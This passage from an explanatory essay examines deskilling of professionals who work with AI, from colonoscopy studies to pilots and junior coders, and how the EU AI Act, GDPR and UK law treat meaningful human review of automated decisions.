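Even if the AI did cause the fall, lack of practice probably wasn't the reason. The doctors still did 47% of their examinations without the AI, and unaided examinations fell only from 795 to 648. People with decades of experience don't forget how to search a bowel in three months. A change of habit is a better explanation. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI, and a mammography study in which readers detected less when they expected AI support.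 A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI's marks may keep waiting when working without it. If so, these clinics already had the remedy that people most often suggest, regular days without AI, and it did not prevent the problem.

Sánchez considers the Polish result a signal that needs confirming, and later studies have not confirmed it. A hospital in Japan put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed its doctors (53, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) for three years. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had high detection rates at the start kept improving even in the rooms without AI, and the others stayed about the same. But people tend to improve over three years anyway, so the study can't show whether the doctors would have improved more without AI.

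The Japanese data also raise a doubt about the measure. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) note that the doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggest that the AI draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. *Reply to Henry and East* gives the counts, 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it in groups of equal size, and argues that the patients in the two groups probably differed. The cancers averaged two centimetres across, so an AI that mainly helps with small growths should have made little difference to whether doctors found them. I can't tell from the counts alone which explanation is right.

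A detection rate that counts an examination as a success if it finds even one tiny adenoma may miss changes in the skill that matters most. In the Polish clinics, the number of advanced adenomas found per unaided examination did not change, but these are too rare for the comparison to be very informative.

The most direct contrary result comes from Norway. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

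| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, so an effect nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. Pedersen and colleagues also tested a different situation, because their doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were switching back and forth. If the Polish doctors had got used to waiting for the marks, that habit may wear off once the marks are gone for good. This would reassure a clinic that loses its AI for months more than one that loses it for an afternoon.

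Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In a published reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues compare their result with the loss of manual skill among pilots, citing *Flying the Needles* (2016) by Haslbeck and Hoermann. In that study, 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the pattern would be expected if flying skill depends on practice.

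In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested the manual and cognitive skills of 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. They found that hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even among pilots who seldom practised them. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. People need these skills to notice that an automatic system has gone wrong, so checking only whether staff can still perform the physical task may miss the more important loss.

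### Juniors who never learn

Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports an experiment in which 52 mostly junior software engineers learned Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Researchers randomly assigned them to write two features with an AI assistant or by hand, and told everyone that a quiz would follow. The AI group scored 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group that coded by hand. The AI group finished the coding about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

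The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The engineers without AI had run into more errors while working, and Anthropic suggests that they learned by fixing them. A junior engineer who doesn't learn to debug will struggle to review an AI's code. In the experiment with hidden faults described earlier, beginners fixed far fewer than advanced programmers did.

Some people in the AI group learned a good deal. Anthropic watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of them by how they had used the assistant:

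| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| It wrote all the code | 4 | Under 40% |
| They asked a question or two, then let it write everything | 4 | Under 40% |
| It found and fixed their errors | 4 | Under 40% |
| It wrote the code, then they asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 65% or more |
| They asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 65% or more |
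| They asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% or more |

The seven engineers who asked only about concepts were also faster than everyone except those who handed all the work to the AI, so learning need not take much time. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, and those who asked about concepts may already have been stronger or more curious, so an employer who required everyone to ask conceptual questions might see a smaller benefit. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of working with Trio.

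*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People solved puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. When help cost less, they asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Here too, the people who asked may already have been struggling.

A manager can't easily see when AI use is keeping someone from learning. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied 10,419 competitive programmers and points out that two of them can turn in the same AI-assisted work although only one has learned from it. Some used AI to support their practice, and others used it in place of practice. Yao's results are consistent with the idea that supervised contests that ban AI admit the first group and keep out the second. A firm that promotes juniors to review AI output should therefore test them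 without AI at some point, however good their assisted work looks. Data on how people use AI can't replace such a test. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the large usage datasets contain millions of observations but no measure of learning, while the experiments that do measure learning have at most about a thousand participants.

Training with AI may also help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at the later work of six Polish endoscopists and found better results among those who had trained with AI. An AI that points out a growth the trainee has overlooked gives her feedback, unlike an assistant that writes a programmer's code for him. But six doctors is a very small sample, and the Norwegian trial found no lasting gain among its less experienced doctors.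 Junior doctors would be expected to improve anyway over the roughly 17 months between that trial's first and last phases, so the lack of a clear change could hide slower learning. Several of these doctors also did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

### What an organisation forgets

People may not notice they have lost a skill until the software that did the work is gone. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a Finnish IT services company with almost 1,000 employees. For more than a decade, specialised software had done nearly all the accounting for the company's fixed assets, such as equipment. In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that did much less, so its accountants had to calculate depreciation, the yearly fall in an asset's value, in spreadsheets.

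The researchers interviewed 16 people at the company and the software's supplier and found that the accountants had lost some of their expertise while the work was automated and had to relearn complex procedures. The accountants were unsure of their work and thought mistakes were likely. They were still answerable for it because accountants can be legally responsible for the tax reports they prepare.

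*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a loss builds up, using what appears to be the same case. Staff who rely on the software become complacent. They pay less attention to what it does, do less to maintain their own competence and check its output less carefully. They then understand the work less well, which makes them rely on the software more. With automation, one accountant said, "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things." Managers become complacent too, so both they and the staff may fail to notice the loss.

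The evidence comes from interviews after the event. Nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived, and some of their trouble must have come from learning an unfamiliar system. Accountants who resented the extra manual work also had a reason to stress how hard it was. The software followed fixed rules, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly people lose a skill when they use modern AI. It does show that a company can depend on a skill for ten years without finding out whether anyone still has it.

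An organisation can lose a skill even if no individual forgets anything. If 15% of a department's staff leave each year and their replacements never do the task by hand, after ten years only about 20% of the staff will have ever done it. Written procedures preserve part of what the people who left knew. They can record what it means to write off an asset, but Rinta-Kahila and colleagues distinguish this from knowing how to do it, which is largely tacit. To keep that practical knowledge, the organisation needs somebody who still does the work occasionally.

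### Which skills an organisation can let go

Keeping every old skill would be wasteful. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that people must let obsolete skills go to benefit from technology, because practising them takes time from learning more useful ones. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer needs to scan every frame for growths can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall, telling dangerous growths from harmless ones and deciding what to do next. They think reallocation becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is unavailable or misleading.

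Surgery has examples of both kinds of skill. Before anaesthesia, a surgeon had to amputate a leg within minutes because the patient was awake. Surgeons no longer train for that speed, and patients are no worse off. A surgeon doesn't need it to tell whether the anaesthetic is working, and if no anaesthetic is available, a planned operation can usually wait. But surgeons still need to be able to do open gallbladder surgery. They now remove most gallbladders by keyhole surgery, using a camera and small cuts, so trainees get little practice at the open operation. In the hardest cases, when heavy bleeding or scar tissue makes the keyhole method unsafe, the surgeon has to switch to the open operation immediately.

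A skill is worth keeping if someone needs it to detect the AI's errors or to carry on working when the AI fails. Open surgery is worth keeping for the second reason, but speed at amputation isn't needed for either. The Finnish accountants need to know which depreciation rule applies to which asset, because otherwise they can't tell whether the software's answer is wrong. They don't need to do long sums by hand, since any spreadsheet can do them.

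How soon the organisation would need the skill also matters. If an accounting system breaks down, a firm may have weeks to hire someone or relearn the procedure, but a doctor whose AI fails during an examination must already have the skill.

### How much unaided work to keep

If a skill passes the test, someone has to practise it, which for live procedures means doing some cases without the AI. Patients in those cases lose the benefit of the AI, but the doctor becomes better able to help other patients when the AI is down or wrong.

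The numbers in this example are invented. A clinic performs 10,000 colonoscopies a year, and the AI is unavailable for 2% of them. The table shows how often doctors find an adenoma.

| | AI working | No AI |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor in practice | 30% | 27% |
| Doctor out of practice | 29.5% | 22% |

The out-of-practice doctor does slightly worse even with the AI, because she spots fewer of the adenomas it misses. Suppose that doing 10% of cases unaided keeps a doctor fully in practice, and that doing 5% prevents half of the loss of skill. The next table shows how many more patients would have undetected adenomas than if everyone had a practised doctor and a working AI.

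| Share of cases done unaided | Missed during outages | Missed in practice cases | Missed with AI on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0 | 49 | 65 |
| 5% | 11 | 27 | 23 | 61 |
| 10% | 6 | 29 | 0 | 35 |
| 20% | 6 | 59 | 0 | 65 |

The best choice is for a clinic to do 10% of its cases unaided. Doing 20% would be no better than doing none, and doing 5% would hardly be worth the effort.

The same comparison works for other jobs. Let $o$ be the share of cases in which the AI is down, and $u$ the share of the remaining cases that staff do unaided. Let $b$ be the benefit of the AI to a practised professional, and let $s_{\text{off}}$ and $s_{\text{on}}$ be what retained skill adds to a case when the AI is down and when it is working. If the practice is enough to retain the skill, it pays when

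$$(1-o)\,u\,b \;<\; o\,s_{\text{off}} + (1-o)\,s_{\text{on}}.$$

With 10% of cases unaided, the left side comes to 29 patients a year and the right side to 59. Of those 59, 10 come from outages and 49 from catching the AI's errors on ordinary days. If practice made no difference on ordinary days, the clinic would lose 29 detections to save 10, and it should find a way to prepare for outages that loses fewer detections. So the case for unaided work depends mostly on $s_{\text{on}}$, which the colonoscopy studies don't measure. A clinic could estimate it by comparing how many of the AI's errors doctors catch with and without regular unaided practice.

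The AI's benefit $b$ is also uncertain. heise online's *Colonoscopy study* describes a German trial with ten doctors who had each done over 10,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 34.5% of patients with AI and 32.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Sánchez describes another trial in which AI raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, where doctors of every skill level found more adenomas with AI. If the AI in the example added 14 points instead of 3, the practice cases would lead to 137 fewer detections a year, more than twice what the retained skill is worth. An organisation should measure the benefit for its own staff before it decides, and can lose fewer detections by choosing practice cases in which the AI helps least.

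The table describes an average year, so it leaves out rare, general failures of the AI. Suppose an update makes the AI useless for a month before anyone notices. The clinic sees about 830 patients in that time, and practised doctors would find adenomas in about 42 more of them than doctors out of practice would. Practised doctors might also notice the fault sooner. A clinic that expected such a month every few years would have a stronger reason to keep its doctors in practice than the table suggests.

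Much of this conflict disappears for work with stored images or documents. A radiologist can read a scan unaided and then look at the AI's answer before she signs the report. The patient still benefits from the AI, and the only drawback of the practice is the extra time it takes.

### Ways of staying in practice

Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial of whether any of the usual methods preserves professionals' skill over months or years of using AI, and the evidence is mostly indirect.

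| Method | Main cost | Main weakness | Evidence on skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled unaided cases | The AI's benefit in those cases | Habits from AI days may carry over | Unaided detection fell in Poland and held up in Japan, though doctors in both places did about half their work without AI |
| Rotation between assisted and unaided work | Handovers, and less time in a specialist role | Long gaps between turns | No trial |
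| Simulation | Staff time and equipment | Covers only the failures that someone thought of | Simulators reveal lost skill in pilots; no trial with AI users |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Extra time on each case | People may try less hard when they know the AI will check | Researchers have tested accuracy, mostly in single sessions |
| Protected training for juniors | Slower work, and the AI's benefit where it may be largest | Juniors may use AI anyway | AI reduced learning in one short trial (Anthropic); no trial of a protected period |

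Judging first did little for accuracy in the trials above, but it might still be worth using to preserve skill. de Jong (2026) warns in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that this benefit is unproven. People may learn to click through a daily prompt, or come to reflect only when the system tells them to. If the system then changed, they would lack both the AI and the habit of questioning themselves. Asking only for an answer seems less likely to make people depend on prompts to reflect than giving them a list of guiding questions, because the professional has to do all the reasoning herself. Scoring these first answers would give her a reason to take them seriously.

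Simulation suits failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. An hour in a simulator can include more AI faults than a year of ordinary work, without withholding the AI from any patient. Simulation can also train the mental skills that the pilots in Casner's study had lost, if trainees have to work out for themselves that something is wrong. That is the hardest part, and trainees don't practise it if they are told at the start that the AI has failed.

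Scheduled unaided work needs to include an ordinary mix of cases, because under delegation professionals see mainly the cases that are difficult for the AI and may forget what a normal case looks like. One day a fortnight would amount to 10% of a full-time doctor's work. Spreading the days out means that a doctor is never long out of practice when an outage occurs, though nobody has established the best interval. The clinic can test intervals by randomly assigning some doctors to one day a fortnight and others to one day a month, then comparing their unaided results. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, which would supply the data.

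Juniors are the hardest group to decide about, because they may gain most from the AI and also most need to work without it. In Norway, the AI raised detection by nearly eight points among the less experienced doctors and had no measurable effect on the others. A hospital can protect patients by having the trainee examine first while a supervisor watches with the AI's marks on a second screen and points out anything the trainee misses. This takes up a supervisor's time but gives the trainee practice and feedback. In a letter published alongside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov also call for sessions without AI and formal tests of competence for trainees. They note that professional societies are already writing guidelines for such training based on scarce evidence.

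## Giving reviewers authority, time and a legal duty

A caseworker who has kept her skills still can't use them to help a claimant if she has only ten seconds per claim or needs a manager's permission to depart from the AI's answer. European and British law attaches growing importance to human review, but reviewers need enough time and authority to act on their own judgement.

### What an override requires

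*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) gives four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs enough causal power to change what the system does or the effects of what it does. She needs epistemic access, meaning she can find out what she needs to know about the system and the case. She needs enough self-control to act on her own judgement, which exhaustion can undermine. She also needs fitting intentions, meaning she is trying to prevent harm and not just clear her queue of cases.

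For someone reviewing decisions in an office, this comes down to five practical requirements:

- She knows the work well enough to recognise a wrong answer.
- She can see the evidence as well as the AI's conclusion.
- She has time to read it.
- She can change the outcome before it takes effect.
- She doesn't suffer for doing so.

If one of these conditions is missing, the others can be useless. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades after the pandemic closed exam halls. EDPS reports that about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The government dropped the grades within days because of public protest.

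The last requirement is easy to overlook, because an organisation can penalise overrides without forbidding them. EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system for fear of the consequences if it later turns out to have been right. Suppose a reviewer thinks that the AI is wrong with probability $p$. She expects blame $B_o$ if she overrides a right answer and $B_f$ if she follows a wrong one. If she wants to avoid blame, she overrides only when

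$$p\,B_f > (1-p)\,B_o, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{B_o}{B_o + B_f}.$$

With equal blame for both mistakes, she overrides whenever she thinks the AI is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brings three times as much blame, she waits until she is 75% sure. She then lets through every answer that she thinks is 50% to 75% likely to be wrong, though overriding them would be right more often than not. Software that demands a written justification for each override and none for each acceptance has a similar effect. (The imbalance can also run the other way. A reviewer who gets the blame for every AI error she approves, and none for her own, will override too much.)

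#### A review that took 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna used software called PxDx to flag claims for tests and treatments that it did not cover for the diagnosis given. A company doctor then signed the refusal. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Under rules in many American states, an insurer's doctor is expected to examine a claim before refusing it on medical grounds.

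At that speed, all 300,000 reviews took about 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, the equivalent of nearly 80 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna therefore could not have fixed the problem by asking its doctors to concentrate harder.

Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software for common, low-cost procedures, and that nobody went without care because the reviews came after treatment. That may be a fair defence of the software. If a claim plainly falls outside the policy, refusing it may take no medical judgement. But then the doctor's signature adds nothing, and it would be more honest to tell patients that a computer refused the claim and explain how to appeal.

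Spending 1.2 seconds on each medical claim is stronger evidence that reviewers did not consider the cases than a high rate of agreement would be. EDPS also describes the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham police in England introduced in 2017 to predict whether suspects would reoffend. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool, though they may have considered each case and agreed with the tool's prediction.

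### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed attempt to turn these requirements into law. Its oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which according to the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or determines who can get a loan. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops the system, from the deployer, who uses it. The table sets out the wording in force since July 2026, from the European Commission's *Article 14*.

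| Clause | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | Providers design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | How many errors a reviewer must catch for oversight to be effective |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse | How to weigh a rare grave harm against many small ones |
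| 14(3) | Measures match the system's risk, autonomy and context. The provider builds them in, or identifies them for the deployer to carry out | Which measures suit which system |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies | How much a busy professional must understand |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | Whether awareness changes what they do |
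| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Whether an explanation that persuades people of wrong answers is good enough |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output | Whether they have the time, and what happens to them afterwards |
| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can stop the system safely | Who notices in time that they should |
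| 14(5) | For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it | Police, border and asylum authorities may be exempt where the law considers this disproportionate |

The aim of Article 14(2) is to prevent harm, so a reviewer who catches a few dangerous failures could meet that aim even if she lowers average accuracy.

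Article 14 applies mainly to providers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. The two articles cover competence, information and power fairly well. Neither mentions time for review or protection from reprisal, though a regulator could reasonably read both into "support". Some firms seem to expect a much looser reading. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that offer an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight.

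#### Naming a bias in law

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that clause 14(4)(b) is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They find no good reason in the legislative history for naming only automation bias. The clause doesn't mention underreliance, which reduced accuracy more than overreliance did in several of the experiments described earlier.

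Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that the duty falls on the wrong party. The provider must make awareness of automation bias possible, but the bias occurs in the deployer's office, and they cite research that traces it partly to motivation and organisation. If a provider puts a warning on the login screen and trains every user, caseworkers in a benefits office with a target of 100 decisions a day will know about the bias and still approve whatever the system proposes. Awareness is a weak remedy even without a target, since physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still followed planted errors.

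The clause is also hard to enforce. To show that a reviewer relied on the AI too much, a regulator needs to know what the right decision was, and many decisions that call for oversight have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and to hold deployers responsible as well as providers. This seems better than writing psychological findings into the statute, because standards are easier to revise when an experiment shows that a popular remedy doesn't work.

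#### When the duties apply

None of these oversight duties binds anyone yet. They were due to start applying in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its author updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring.
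- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, listed in Annex I.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published the first standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, and were still working on the others. A provider who follows a published standard gets a legal presumption of compliance, but no such standard yet defines effective human oversight.

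The Omnibus also softened a general duty on staff training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI, but now they have to take measures to support that literacy. The stricter requirement that people overseeing high-risk systems be competent and trained still applies.

### When a human signature is not enough

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

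Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, describes Article 22 as covering decisions without "meaningful human involvement". On that reading, an organisation could not escape the article by having someone click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice addressed a related problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A woman had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave her only general information. It argued that it only produced scores and the lenders made the decisions.

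The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the customer would have had no useful right against anyone, because the bank did not know how the score worked and the agency could say it had made no decision.

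The court based its ruling on what determines the outcome, regardless of who signs the letter. The ruling is limited, though, because it concerned a score that one company sold to another and set no threshold for "draws strongly". A bank that refuses 95% of applicants with low scores might be copying the score or finding real reasons to refuse, and the court didn't have to say how to tell the difference.

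In the largest recent case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending drivers who were suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, with no human reviewer involved, and for telling them too little about it. Drivers with persistently low ratings lost their accounts permanently. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers 2018 to 2022. Uber has since stopped the practice. It has also appealed, so a court may still change the result.

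The authority's deputy chair said, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human" (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). A company may respond by adding the cheapest human reviewer it can find. The SCHUFA reasoning suggests that such a reviewer would be poor protection against the next fine, and certainly would not help a driver who had lost his income.

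### The British approach

Britain inherited Article 22 but replaced it on 5 February 2026 with new rules under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as moving from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain more tightly restricted.

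The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". In judging this, an organisation must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated assessment of someone's characteristics or behaviour. Legal commentary published by Chambers adds that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. An automated refusal would therefore still count as solely automated if a manager only heard appeals against it.

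The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, is still working on detailed guidance. It published a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), in March 2026, and in November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called the guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

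The advantage of the British rules is that a company that may lawfully automate a decision has less reason to hire people to pretend to make it. The disadvantage is that wrong decisions stand unless the people affected challenge them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an automated system wrongly refuses 500 people, one in ten complains, and every complaint succeeds. The process corrects 50 errors. A reviewer who caught only 30% of the errors beforehand would have corrected 150, including some for people who would never have complained. However, people who complain can supply facts that were never in the file, which a reviewer working only from the file would have missed.

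### Green's case against requiring oversight

Ben Green thinks rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, since they miss the algorithm's errors and often make decisions worse by overriding it. Yet an official who wants to use a flawed or controversial algorithm can answer critics by pointing to the human who checks it. In Green's view, the requirement therefore makes the algorithm easier to adopt without protecting anyone, and shifts responsibility from the people who chose it to the front-line staff who operate it.

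Green proposes "institutional oversight". Before a public body adopts an algorithm, it must justify using one for the decision at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives then review that justification and can reject it. This puts the burden of proof on the institution, which can no longer assume that a reviewer will catch the algorithm's errors.

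The economist Johannes Walter complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea". American states such as Maryland and Texas are building public-sector AI rules that include human review, which Spatola fears will become "procedural theater" where officials lack the conditions to exercise judgement.

#### Whether a right to override reassures people too much

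One experiment bears on both of Green's steps. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe how 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted other people's scores in a maths test from short profiles. The students could take advice from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers made the advice from the two sources almost identical and told the students that both were equally accurate on average.

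When participants had to accept the advice unchanged, they chose the model over the human source 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, that figure rose by 7 percentage points, and they were more confident in their predictions. Being able to intervene made the algorithm more attractive, much as Green would expect.

On average, their adjustments made the advice less accurate, though the loss was not statistically significant for those who used the model. Participants were also less likely to adjust advice with large errors than advice with small ones, and when they did, they changed it by less. This is more worrying, because a reviewer who is there as a safeguard against serious errors should do the opposite.

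The participants had no special skill at the task and may have had no way to tell which advice was badly wrong, so a professional with independent information could do much better. Greater use of the AI also could not improve accuracy here, because the human advice was just as good. In a workplace, the alternative to the AI may be worse, so letting staff adjust its answers can improve overall accuracy even if the adjustments do slight harm, provided staff would otherwise use the AI less. Suppose that staff are right 70% of the time alone and an AI 80% of the time, and that staff use the AI in 66% of cases if they can't adjust its answers and 73% if they can. Overall accuracy is 76.6% without adjustment and 77.3% with it, minus any accuracy lost through the adjustments. Letting staff adjust is worthwhile as long as it lowers accuracy by less than about one percentage point in the cases where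 they use the AI.

#### Replies to Green

Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is broader than the evidence supports. The endoscopists described earlier and the orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays corrected many more AI errors than they introduced errors of their own. This weakens his proposal only slightly, because if oversight works in some places and not in others, an institution has even more reason to find out whether its own works.

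A more serious reply is that the process an algorithm would replace has usually never been tested either. Parole boards made decisions for decades before anyone compared them with a points table. If a public body must prove its case before it adopts an algorithm but not before it keeps an unaided caseworker, the rule protects bad human decisions. The fair comparison is with current practice, and it should include the algorithm alone as an option.

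Public bodies may also be unable to prove that their reviewers catch the most serious failures in real work, because these are too rare to show up in a test of ordinary size. A strict version of Green's rule would then permit oversight of common, mild errors and forbid it for rare, terrible ones. Planted errors, which the next section covers, are a partial answer. It would be more sensible to demand evidence in proportion to how heavily the institution relies on the reviewer. A council that says its system is safe because a caseworker checks every decision should have to show that the checks work, while one that presents the caseworker as one safeguard among several should have to show less.

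The remaining reply is that people want a human decision for reasons other than catching errors, so we can't judge from a test of accuracy whether a reviewer is worth having.

### Reasons for a human decision besides accuracy

The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman make this case for medicine in a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at tasks such as diagnosing from written cases, but argue that deciding what to do next has no single correct answer, because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. Clinical trials also leave out many of the patients doctors see, such as those with several illnesses or with goals the trial did not measure. A good doctor therefore sometimes departs from the textbook,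 and they argue that "someone must answer for that deviation."

A man of 85 with a slow-growing cancer may want above all to stay out of hospital until his granddaughter's wedding. A doctor who delays his treatment may be right even if the delay shortens his expected life. Even a perfect prediction of his survival would not determine whether to treat him now, whereas in Meehl's broken leg example the clinician knows a fact that makes the formula's prediction wrong. A study that scored decisions by survival would count the doctor's choice as a wrong override.

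An AI could also ask the man about the wedding, and might listen for longer than a doctor with ten minutes, so the need to weigh circumstances is not by itself a reason to involve a human. Parsons and Rodman base their case on accountability. They argue that a clinician who will answer for the result, and expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

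That is plausible, but having a stake can also distort a decision. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a needless scan because patients rarely sue over one. Hospitals can also answer for decisions by paying compensation, retraining staff or withdrawing a faulty system, which a junior doctor can't do. The argument shows that somebody with power must be answerable for what happens to the patient, but not that this must be an individual who decides each case.

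That step is easier to take for decisions by the state. A family facing eviction because an office stopped its benefit has a claim to be heard, so whoever decides must take in what the family says and be open to changing the decision. One reason is that the family knows things that aren't in the file. The other is respect, since many people would feel wronged if no human had ever considered whether they should lose their home, even if the decision was correct. People who don't share this intuition will find the argument hard to accept, and someone who waits eight months for a human hearing may prefer a fast, accurate machine.

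#### What a nominal reviewer contributes

Even if all of these reasons are good, a Cigna doctor who signs a refusal in 1.2 seconds serves none of them. She can't give any reasons for refusing the claim beyond the software's. She has not heard the patient, and she knows nothing about the patient's circumstances because she has not opened the file. Parsons and Rodman themselves hold that a clinician truly owns a decision only if she has thought it through and has something to lose if it goes wrong. The doctor's signature gives the patient someone to complain about, but the patient could just as well complain about the company.

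The reasons besides accuracy for involving people therefore support having them make fewer decisions and take more care over each. Cigna's doctors spent 100 hours on 300,000 refusals, enough time to give 400 patients 15 minutes each. An insurer could reserve that time for patients who ask for it, or for refusals that would do the most harm. Most patients would get an openly automated decision, which some would rightly resent, but doctors would read the files of the patients whose cases they decided.

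### How blame reaches people with little control

A nominal reviewer may do nothing for the person affected by a decision and still be useful to the organisation when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system can absorb the blame in the same way, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

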